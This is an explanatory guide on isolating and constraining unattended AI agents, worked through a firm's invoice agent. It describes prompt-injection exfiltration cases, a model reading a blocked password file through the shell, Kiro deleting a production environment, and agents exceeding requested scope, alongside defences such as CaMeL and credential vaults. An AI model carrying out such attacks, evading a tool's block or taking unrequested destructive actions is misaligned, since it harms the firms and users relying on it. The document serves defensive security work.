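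### A fresh environment or a lasting one

The harness can create a new environment for each run and delete it afterwards, or keep the same one for months. Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent installs a faulty program for reading PDFs, which sometimes misreads a comma as a decimal point. If the harness keeps the environment, the program is still there on Friday and may have misread a week of invoices. Deleting the environment after Monday's run removes the program, along with any work that wasn't saved elsewhere, such as a half-finished comparison of prices. The agent then has to reinstall its tools for each run, and may well choose the same faulty program again.

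Lasting environments are riskier when several people use them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. Agache and colleagues show that information can easily persist even in a service that seems temporary. Lambda reuses a virtual machine for many calls to the same function, so their sample function, which only adds one to a counter in memory, returns a higher number each time. Lambda never shares a machine between different functions, and it recycles each machine within 12 hours.

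Many systems combine the two approaches by starting each run from a saved template. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a developer defines the installed software and network rules once, and Anthropic creates a separate sandbox from that definition for each session. SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, lets the user install packages in a temporary virtual machine and type "save" to keep them for later machines. This avoids repeating the setup, but anything harmful in the machine when the user saves it will also be in every later machine, so it is safer for a person to build and review the template before any agent runs.

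A harness can also keep a lasting environment but make its changes reversible. Sandlock can hold a program's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which records only what has changed since the last checkpoint and can save or restore an environment in under 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a harness could save a checkpoint before every command. But choosing which checkpoint to restore still requires a person or a test to detect the damage, and the faulty PDF reader might go unnoticed for weeks.

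Discarding the environment also doesn't affect anything the agent stores elsewhere. The note about the fuel surcharge would remain in the agent's memory no matter how often the harness replaced the computer.

### Limits on processor time, memory, disk and duration

Code can also harm a computer by using too much of its resources. A badly written script might start copies of itself until the computer freezes, or fill the disk with temporary files. A sandbox can limit each resource separately, and what happens when code reaches a limit depends on the resource.

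Sandlock limits a program's share of processor time by pausing and resuming it, so the program runs more slowly but can still finish. It ends a program that exceeds its memory limit. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a program limited to four processes received an error when it tried to start another, and Sandlock stopped one that tried to exceed 64 MB of memory. With an optional disk quota, writes beyond the limit fail with a "no space" error. Wang and Zheng say their method is good enough for buggy code, but cgroups, the Linux kernel's resource controls, are stronger against code written to exhaust memory. Containers normally use cgroups.

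A Firecracker machine has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of processor cores. Firecracker can also limit the machine's disk and network use, in both operations and bytes per second. These limits stop one busy machine from slowing down its neighbours. They do little to prevent leaks, though, because a supplier's bank details take up only a few bytes and would fit within any practical rate limit.

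A time limit stops a program that is stuck but uses few resources. In early 2019, Lambda stopped any function still running after 15 minutes. A time limit can also interrupt useful work, so the invoice agent would need the same protection against duplicate payments that it needs in case of a crash.

None of these limits necessarily stops the agent itself. The sandbox is mostly idle while the model chooses the next step, so an agent could run all night on very little processor time. A harness that runs outside the sandbox, as in Managed Agents, can also keep calling the model after the sandbox shuts down.

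### Separating test from production

Engineers normally test changes on a system separate from "production", the system that does a firm's real work. The wholesaler could test its agent on a copy of the accounting system with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank. If the agent drafted a payment of £80,000 instead of £800, the bookkeeper could correct the prompt and run the test again.

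Test and production environments need separate credentials and data as well as separate computers. An agent in a new virtual machine can still delete real records if the machine contains a password for the production system, and misconfigured network rules can let a test environment reach real systems. The simplest safeguard is to create different accounts for test and production and never put a production credential in the test environment. The two environments should otherwise be as similar as possible, because an agent that handles tidy, invented invoices may still fail on a blurred scan from a real supplier.

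An agent that maintains software may need access to production, where ordinary code can restrict what it does. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a sample policy for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. The policy prevents agents from deleting a running service or reducing it to zero copies. If an agent decides that something should be deleted, it has to propose the deletion as a change for review.

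Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted the environment behind Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. Docker proposes giving each agent an identity with narrow permissions. Docker is promoting its own sandbox, so its account deserves some caution. But the proposal makes sense, because isolating the computer Kiro ran on would not have protected a system that Kiro had permission to delete.

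### How people isolate agents in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, mostly coding tools and agents that operate a web browser. Of the 13 agents for business workflows, seven had documentation on how customers could set up guardrails, but none had any on sandboxing.

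Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the findings, so more than nine agents may have sandboxes. Missing documentation is still a problem for the wholesaler, which can't inspect a vendor's servers and has no other way to find out whether an agent is sandboxed. Sandboxing may matter less for some business agents. Staufer and colleagues say that HubSpot's agents work mainly on a firm's internal databases and tools, which creates "a natural sandbox". That limits the effect on outsiders, but the firm's own database may be what it most needs to protect.

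Prasakis's 2026 survey gives a newer but rougher count for agents on people's own computers. Of the 80 people surveyed, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 21 said they had never considered it and nine thought the security wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis recruited people from his own network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and describes the results as anecdotal. A third of the sample worked in security, so the rate among ordinary users is probably lower than 38%. Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with networking, eight with having to set everything up again and seven with sharing files. These problems seem easier to fix than a lack of interest, but they can't explain why 21 people had never considered a sandbox.

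Docker's survey *The State of Agentic AI* found a much higher figure, with 94% of respondents using containers to develop or run agents. The share that sandbox their agents may be lower, because many firms use containers only to move software between servers, and a container that holds the harness, the passwords and the agent's code together doesn't isolate them from one another.

Cloud products usually choose how to isolate the agent for the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents like Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files, network restrictions and resource limits. According to AI Central, Anthropic sets up a container for each run of a Claude Code routine. On a personal computer, isolation is often weaker. Prasakis lists the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that don't use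 a virtual machine.

### The invoice agent on a laptop and in a virtual machine

Suppose the wholesaler first runs the invoice agent under the bookkeeper's account on her laptop, then moves it into a small virtual machine on the same laptop. The virtual machine has its own disk and a fixed share of memory. It can use one shared folder of invoices and connect to the mail service and the accounting system.

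| Possible harm | On the laptop | In the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the bookkeeper's other documents | Yes | No |
| Reads passwords saved in her browser | Yes | No, unless someone copies them in |
| Installs a harmful program on the laptop | Yes | No, only inside the virtual machine |
| Interferes with her other programs | Yes | No |
| Uses all the laptop's memory | Yes | No, only its fixed share |
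| Turns on the camera | Possibly | No, unless someone connects it |
| Deletes or alters files in the invoice folder | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts a payment to a fraudster | Yes | Yes |

The first six harms disappear as long as the virtual machine has no serious flaw. The invoice folder is still at risk because the bookkeeper shared it. SideKernel automatically shares the folder the user starts it from, and Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in that folder. If the bookkeeper started it from her main documents folder, the first harm would return. Firecracker's engineers chose not to let virtual machines open the host's folders directly, partly for security. It would be safer for the wholesaler to copy each invoice into the virtual machine and keep the original outside.

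The false payment is still possible because it takes effect in the accounting system, outside the virtual machine. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated". The agent needs its connection to the accounting system to do its job. If a fraudster's email makes the agent a confused deputy, its payment request goes through that permitted connection, just as it would if the agent ran on the laptop or on a separate computer in a locked room.

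## Limiting network access, tools and credentials

Running the invoice agent in a virtual machine doesn't protect the accounting system from it. What an agent can do to other systems depends on the network connections it can open, the tools it can call and the credentials attached to them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests identifying the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before another independent decision is needed. For the invoice agent, that might be a bad draft if it can only draft payments, but it is the loss of the money if it can also release them.

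### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent has matched an £800 invoice from the packaging supplier to an order and is ready to draft the payment.

1. The model's response contains a call to the payment tool, with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount.
2. The harness checks the call. It confirms that the agent may use this tool and that the amount is below the £5,000 limit. *LivePI* (2026) describes a fuller check that also considers what the call would do, what it might cost and whether the session has already taken in untrusted material.
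3. The tool's code, running in the sandbox, prepares a request to the accounting system. It has a meaningless placeholder where the key should be. The sandbox's only way out is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network traffic.
4. The proxy compares the destination with a list of allowed ones and refuses the request if it isn't there.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, logs the request and sends it on.
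6. The accounting system checks the key and applies its own rules. It either saves the draft or refuses, and the answer returns to the model as the result of the tool call.

Each check relies on different information. The harness has the tool's name and arguments, while the proxy has the request's destination and perhaps its contents. Only the accounting system has a record of whether the firm has already paid the invoice. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, so the payment system should enforce the maximum amount. This matters most when the agent can run its own code, because that code could contact the accounting system directly, bypassing the payment tool and the harness's £5,000 limit.

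### Lists of allowed destinations

A list of allowed destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can always set up a new website. The invoice agent needs only two entries, the mail service and the accounting system.

A list of allowed sites works only if all traffic has to go through the proxy that enforces it. Anthropic describes a container that has no network connection of its own, so programs inside can reach the outside only through a channel to the proxy. The proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox checks the host name a program supplies but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code can sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts traffic can give stronger protection but is harder to set up.

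A correct list of allowed sites can still let data out, because it controls which site receives the data but not whose account on that site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains by default, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reported that the security firm PromptArmor had found that a prompt injection could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Any allowed site that accepts uploads, messages or comments carries a similar risk. If the invoice agent can send email through the mail service, it can send the firm's supplier list to anyone, and the proxy would detect only a connection to an allowed site.

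An agent can also leak data just by reading web pages. A request for a page includes the page's address, and an address can contain private information. Anthropic guarded against this in Claude's chat product by letting the model open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages the model had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, employer and home city. The pages contained links for each letter of the alphabet, so the model's choice of links spelled out these details. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

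Lists of allowed domains also go out of date. Salesforce's software allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data there.

### Keys the agent can use but not see

If the accounting system's key is in the sandbox, a prompt injection can make the agent send it to an outsider, who can then use it from anywhere. A credential vault keeps the key outside the sandbox. In Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the developer stores the key in the vault along with the hosts that may receive it, and programs in the sandbox get a placeholder. Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox, but only if the request is going to one of those hosts. Docker's sandboxes also use placeholders.

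The developer can also choose which part of the request may contain the key. Most services expect it in a header, which holds technical details about the request. Anthropic says allowing the key only in the header is narrower, because agents often build the body of a request from the material they are working on. If the key could also appear in the body, an agent might write the placeholder into a comment or document on an allowed site, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

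Vaults don't work with every program. Some services require a signature computed from the key, and a program that has only the placeholder will compute the wrong one. Others exchange the key for a temporary token, which comes back into the sandbox where the agent can read it. Anthropic advises developers to do this exchange themselves and put the token in the vault. Developers can also run the whole tool outside the sandbox, so that the agent sends an instruction such as "draft this payment" and a separate service makes the authenticated request.

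A vault prevents theft of the key but not its misuse in permitted requests. If the key allows changes to suppliers' bank details, a prompt injection can make the agent request one, and the proxy will add the key as it does for any other request to the accounting system. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even though it never receives the key. If the accounting system can also email reports, the agent could use it to send the firm's records to an outsider without contacting the mail service. Anthropic's deployment guide warns developers to check for this when an agent has broad credentials for an allowed site.

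### General and narrow tools

A shell runs whatever command the model writes, and a browser lets the model visit pages and fill in forms. These general tools are popular because one of them can replace hundreds of specialized ones. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* recommends command-line programs, which an agent runs through a shell, as a quick way to connect the agent to other services.

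General tools such as a shell are hard to restrict because many commands can produce the same result. By default, the file-reading tool in Google's coding product Antigravity could not open certain files that often contain passwords. In a test that Willison described in November 2025, the model tried that tool, was blocked, and then read the file through the shell. NIST warns that agents may try several ways to reach a goal and could find forgotten credentials even when their own permissions are strictly limited.

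A narrow tool does one job within fixed limits. The wholesaler's tool could draft payments of up to £5,000 each to approved suppliers. The model would fill in the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount, and the tool's code would look up the bank account. Since the tool has no field for an account number, nothing in an email could make the model enter a false one.

OpenAI gives an example in which limiting suppliers and amounts isn't enough. An invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the price may both be within the limits, but nobody asked the agent to commit the firm to a new contract. The firm could prevent this by requiring an order number for each payment and giving the agent no way to create orders.

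Narrow tools take more work because somebody has to write and maintain each one, and the bookkeeper has to handle any invoice that doesn't fit, such as one for half a delivery. An update can also broaden a tool from an outside company, for example by letting a connection that could only read records change them. OpenAI recommends blocking such new actions until someone has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, since a tool that reads customer records and one that sends messages are much riskier together than apart.

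### What the firm can undo

Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. The most dangerous writes are those that nobody can reverse, such as a payment to a fraudster. Reading doesn't change any records, but if the agent passes on what it has read, the firm can't undo the disclosure.

Three possible designs for the invoice agent show how much each kind of limit helps. In the first two, the agent has a shell and the key has all the bookkeeper's rights. The second also has a list of allowed destinations and a vault. In the third, the agent can only read the invoice mailbox, look up orders and draft payments with a narrow tool, and any code it writes runs in a sandbox without network access.

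| Possible effect | Shell, open network, key in the sandbox | Shell, allowed destinations, key in a vault | Narrow tools only | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key for use elsewhere | Yes | No | No | It can cancel the key, but not what a thief did with it |
| Send payroll records to an outsider | Yes, through any site | Yes, by email | No | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if someone notices before the next payment |
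| Release a payment | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Draft a payment that the firm doesn't owe | Yes | Yes | Yes, to an approved supplier, up to £5,000 | Yes |

The network limits and the vault fully prevent only one of the five effects, because the agent still has a general tool and a powerful key. They would help more if the firm also gave the key fewer rights. Even the narrow design can't stop a plausible false invoice from producing a draft, so the accounting system should also check that the order is real and unpaid.

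### Prompt injection and agents that start by themselves

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, so the bookkeeper's instructions and a supplier's email arrive in the same prompt. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the model can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails helps, but an attacker can keep trying new wording.

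An agent triggered by an outside event is exposed to this attack by design. When the bookkeeper starts a chatbot herself, the attack can reach it only if she shows it a page containing the attack. The invoice agent has to read text from strangers to do its job, so a fraudster can write the text, send it to the agent and choose the time without anyone at the firm doing anything.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%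 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack success rate of 0.5% isn't very reassuring for an agent that accepts email from anyone. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. In August 2026, Willison described a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides automatically whether to allow each action. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and it applies only to the 72 scenarios tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking software package. Gray Swan's competition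 continued through August 2026, with scenarios that included unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Willison's test and the Rule of Two

Willison's test is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If it has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, because attackers will look for the 5% of attacks missed by a product that claims to detect 95%.

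The invoice agent needs to read orders and strangers' emails, so outside communication is the one to remove. If the agent has to query an invoice, it could use a narrow tool that sends a fixed message to the supplier's address on file, with only the invoice number filled in. Willison also considers outside communication generally the easiest to restrict. In June 2026, OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests but doesn't stop prompt injections from affecting the answers.

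Willison's test covers only data theft. An agent could pass it and still pay a fraudster, because a fraudulent payment doesn't require any private information to leave the firm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and covers harmful actions as well. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
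- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. It could give up A by reading messages only from trusted senders, B by running in a test environment without real data, or C by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft.

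For the wholesaler, giving up B would make the agent useless. Giving up A would mean accepting only known suppliers, but a thief might control a known supplier's mailbox. Giving up C fits best, because the agent can draft payments and the bookkeeper can release them. Strictly speaking, a draft also changes the accounting system's state, so the firm has to decide which changes are harmless enough to ignore.

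An agent that processes untrusted input and can change state or communicate externally could post false reviews or send spam if an attacker took control of it, even without access to private data. Yet Meta's diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". In its text, Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user might approve a warning without reading it. Meta also accepts that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, such as many triggered agents, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

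The rule applies only "within a session", so it can also miss attacks that span several sessions. An agent could save a false note from a fraudster's email, and that note could influence a later session in which the agent reads no untrusted material but can make payments. Each session would satisfy the rule unless the firm treated the agent's memory as an untrusted input.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

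CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to limit what an injected instruction can do even if a model follows it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-model design. A privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check each tool call against a policy before making it.

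For the invoice agent, the trusted request would be the bookkeeper's saved prompt. The privileged model might write a program that gets the supplier, order number and amount from the email, finds the order, and drafts a payment if the details match. It writes this program before either model has read the email. If the email contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for changing them.

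The email can still affect the values in the program. A false amount could cause a wrong payment or make the program follow a different existing branch. CaMeL relies on policies to limit such harm. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent may transfer money only to a verified contact.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a supplier's email triggered an agent and the harness passed the email to the privileged model as a request, CaMeL would no longer protect the agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can also fail between agents, even when CaMeL protects each one separately. In their test, one agent summarised a database that contained an injected instruction and put the summary in its request to a second agent. The second agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted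 and emailed private data to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data to the second agent through separate channels, so that its privileged model receives only the instructions.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness by testing five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the strongest two.

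They measured security on a different benchmark, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
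| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from the two models that were easiest to attack. GPT-5.5's attack success rate was already zero without CaMeL, so a firm using that model would lose some usefulness for no measured gain. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may only reflect the attacks in this benchmark, since large competitions have found successful attacks against every leading model tested. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results don't show how well it stops false data from causing harm, or how much further the policies would reduce usefulness.

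Most of the failures occurred because the program's steps were set too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that an extra step was needed, but the program couldn't add one. In other cases, a second agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued without adjusting for the change. This might be less of a problem for an invoice agent, because it does nearly the same task every day and the bookkeeper could have someone check the program once and reuse it. The agent would still have trouble with a supplier who sent three invoices in one file, unless the program allowed for that.

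Xiang and colleagues think fixed plans are too brittle for general-purpose agents, which have to adapt when a program is missing or a service has changed. They point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for these defences, require the agent to change its plan or policy. Results from AgentDojo may therefore understate how much fixed plans would limit agents in practice.

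### Checking each tool call instead

A less restrictive approach lets the agent plan freely and has ordinary code check each tool call against a policy. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into such checks and compares them with simpler defences on the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | None |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | 36.5% | Almost none |
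| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 31.9% | Almost none |
| Choosing the allowed tools once for each task | 11.8% | 20.8 points |
| *NOMOS*, checking each call | None reached the attacker | 8.3 points |

Choosing an agent's tools once for each task interferes more with legitimate work than checking each call does, and it gives less protection. It removes some tools that the legitimate task needs, and a tool that remains can still do harm when called with the wrong arguments.

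The choice of policy strongly affects how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, whose policy checks stopped every attack in AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) later compared FIDES's policy with a newer one, based on where data came from, in the same enforcement system. Both kept successful attacks below 1%, but agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under the newer one. FIDES's policy blocks important actions once untrusted text has entered the model's context. Applied directly to the invoice agent, it would block every payment draft, because each run starts with an email from outside.

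These percentages come from different models and set-ups, so they don't show that *NOMOS* is better than CaMeL. AgentDojo also has a flaw that can make defences look less useful than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text replaces the bill's contents. Even an agent that ignored the attack would fail, because the details it needs are gone. The benchmark's security scores, however, can make defences look safer than they are. Xiang and colleagues note that its attacks are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and adapt.

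Fixed rules can't cover every decision, so Xiang and colleagues would still use a model for some, such as whether to allow a change of plan. They would give that model only a short structured description of the change, not the email or web page that led to it, so an attacker would have much less room to influence its answer. Other cases are ambiguous even for a perfect model. If a supplier asks for half the money early because of a cash shortage, whether to agree depends on what the firm wants, so the agent would have to ask someone.

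## Limits on runs that nobody is watching

If the bookkeeper is at her desk, she can answer the invoice agent's question within a minute. At 2 a.m., the agent has to wait until morning or continue without an answer. Errors also last longer, because she would notice a failed login and fix it, but an unattended agent might fail the same way every half hour all night. The agent also needs a place to send its results, because nobody has a chat window open.

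An unattended agent doesn't necessarily stop at an error. According to AI Central, a Claude Code routine tries other approaches when it meets an unexpected one. This helps if a file has moved, but it is more worrying if the accounting system has rejected a request, because the agent may find another way to do exactly what the firm wanted to block.

### Approval when the bookkeeper is away

An agent that needs approval to draft any payment above £5,000 receives an invoice for £6,400 at 7 p.m. on a Friday. The bookkeeper who can give that approval returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. A safe procedure for handling the invoice has six steps.

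1. Pause. The harness holds the tool call before it reaches the accounting system.
2. Save state. The harness records the exact call, including the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account, along with a deadline. The program can then shut down.
3. Notify. The bookkeeper gets a message with these details and a link to a page where she has to log in. An emailed "yes" wouldn't be enough, because someone could forge it.
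4. Wait. The paused run uses no tokens, and the agent can handle other invoices in separate runs.
5. Expire or resume. If she hasn't answered by noon on Wednesday, the harness cancels the call and tells her. If she approves it, her answer wakes the agent and the harness loads the saved state.
6. Check the facts again. Ordinary code confirms that the supplier hasn't withdrawn the invoice, that the order is still unpaid and that the bank account on file is the same. Only then does the harness make the saved call.

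The last step matters if, for example, the supplier sends a corrected invoice for £4,600 on Saturday. The agent drafts that payment without approval because it is below the limit. On Monday the bookkeeper opens the older request and approves it. Without a second check, the firm would have two drafts for the same goods. Her approval should also cover only the saved call, so if the model writes a new one with a different amount, the harness has to request approval again.

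The service behind a tool can also ask for approval. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」* reports that Claude and Claude Code gained elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2026. MCP is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Elicitation lets a server pause a tool call, ask the user for input through a form or link, and then resume. It is meant for steps such as spending money or deleting data. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using it to collect sensitive information.

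Ending a run before the step that needs approval is simpler than pausing it there, because the harness has no state to save. In Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox*, a scheduled task scans a Gmail account every hour and drafts replies, but the user has to review and send each one. But the drafts can go out of date, and Gmail won't check whether a reply written on Friday still makes sense on Monday.

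### The outbox

Anthropic's design for always-on agents has five core parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The outbox governs how the agent's work reaches the user. A chatbot barely needs one because its user is already reading the conversation, but the final message of a 2 a.m. run could sit unread in the session log for months.

An outbox could work like the event inbox in reverse. The harness would save each outgoing message in a table, and a separate program would deliver it and mark it as sent. If the chat service was down, the program could try again later without starting another run or calling the model again. The outbox could also hold messages to suppliers until the bookkeeper approved them, and combine routine results into one morning summary.

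The delivery program also has to choose a channel. The software company Obvious describes a system that chooses based on where the user is. If the user is active in the chat, the system sends no notification. If they are elsewhere in the app, it shows a notice there, and if the app is open in a background tab, it sends a desktop notification. It uses an outside channel only when it can't detect the user.

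AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes a program whose background agents contact the user only when they finish or get stuck. This avoids many unnecessary messages, but the user would also hear nothing from an agent that never started. The wholesaler could ask for a short message every morning, such as "six invoices handled, one waiting for you". If it didn't arrive, the bookkeeper would know that something had failed.

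### Budgets

An unattended agent needs numerical limits because nobody is there to stop it if, for example, it sends the same email 40 times. Each kind of limit stops a different failure.

| Limit | Failure it stops | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | A program that hangs | Many short runs |
| Tokens per run | A model that keeps rereading files or retrying a tool | A loop that starts a new run each time |
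| Money per day | Many runs that are each cheap | A harmful action that costs almost nothing |
| Actions per run or day | Dozens of emails or drafts | One bad payment |
| Simultaneous runs | A burst of events that starts competing runs | A loop with one run at a time |

A spending limit alone may not stop a run that hangs. According to AI Central, Anthropic's Managed Agents cost eight cents per session-hour, plus tokens. A session that hung for the 62-hour weekend would add about $5 to the bill, which nobody would notice. A ten-minute time limit would stop it on Friday evening.

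The firm also needs separate limits on what it spends to run the agent and on what the agent can pay out. The £5,000 threshold applies to each payment, so it wouldn't stop 40 drafts of £4,900, which add up to £196,000. The accounting system could enforce a daily total as well.

Ordinary code should do the counting, and it has to save the daily totals outside the run, or they would reset to zero every time the agent starts. When a run reaches a limit, the harness should stop it, save its state and put a message in the outbox. It should also keep the remaining events in the queue, because otherwise a busy day at the end of the month could exhaust the budget and cause the firm to lose genuine invoices.

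Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests having one agent monitor costs, tool failures and unsafe actions, and another trigger a rollback or a "kill switch" when something crosses a threshold. For simple numerical thresholds, a few lines of code seem more reliable than a second agent.

### An agent that triggers itself

Suppose the invoice agent runs whenever an email arrives in the firm's accounts mailbox, and it emails a summary of each run to that same mailbox. The summary starts a new run. The model finds no invoice, and the harness sends another summary to report this, which starts the next run.

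If each cycle takes two minutes, the agent does 30 runs an hour, or 450 between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. At 5,000 tokens each, they use 2.25 million tokens. Each run is short, harmless and uses few tokens, so none reaches a per-run limit. A limit on simultaneous runs doesn't help because the runs happen one at a time. Checking event identifiers for duplicates doesn't help either, because every summary is a new message.

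A daily limit of 50 runs would stop the loop, but it is better to prevent it by having the event handler ignore messages from the agent's own address. This filter would not stop a loop that includes another system. For example, the agent might ask a supplier about a missing order number and receive an automatic "we are on holiday" reply, which starts a run that asks again. The harness could ignore messages marked as automatic replies and allow only one unanswered question per invoice. When agents call each other, each call can carry a counter that goes up by one each time, and the harness can refuse any call whose counter is above a limit such as five.

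### A small risk repeated every day

An agent that runs often can be likely to make a serious mistake at some point, even if each run is quite safe. If runs are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of an action outside the agent's scope, the chance of at least one such action in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Runs per day | Runs per year | Chance of at least one out-of-scope action | Average number per year |
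|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 31% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2,190 | 89% | 2.2 |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and current agents do worse in tests. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the set-up. OpenHands, which asks permission to continue, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. At 0.2%, an agent that runs once a day has a 52% chance of going beyond the request at least once in a year. These rates don't carry over directly to invoices, because the test scenarios were about software and many of the extra actions may have been minor.

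The runs are probably not independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a memory, so one false note can cause the same mistake many times. Suppose out-of-scope actions come in batches of ten but still average 2.2 a year. The firm would expect 0.22 batches a year, and the chance of at least one out-of-scope action in a year would fall from 89% to about 20%. But each batch would leave the bookkeeper with ten bad actions to find and correct. The risk can also change over time, for example when a new version of the model arrives or a fraudster finds wording that works.

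Runs that find nothing to do carry less risk. If the agent polled the mailbox every half hour, the 42 empty runs a day would have no new invoice to pay and no new text that could contain an injection. If each empty run carried a hundredth of the normal risk, these runs would raise the yearly chance of at least one out-of-scope action only from 89% to 90%. If they were as risky as the others, such an action would be almost certain.

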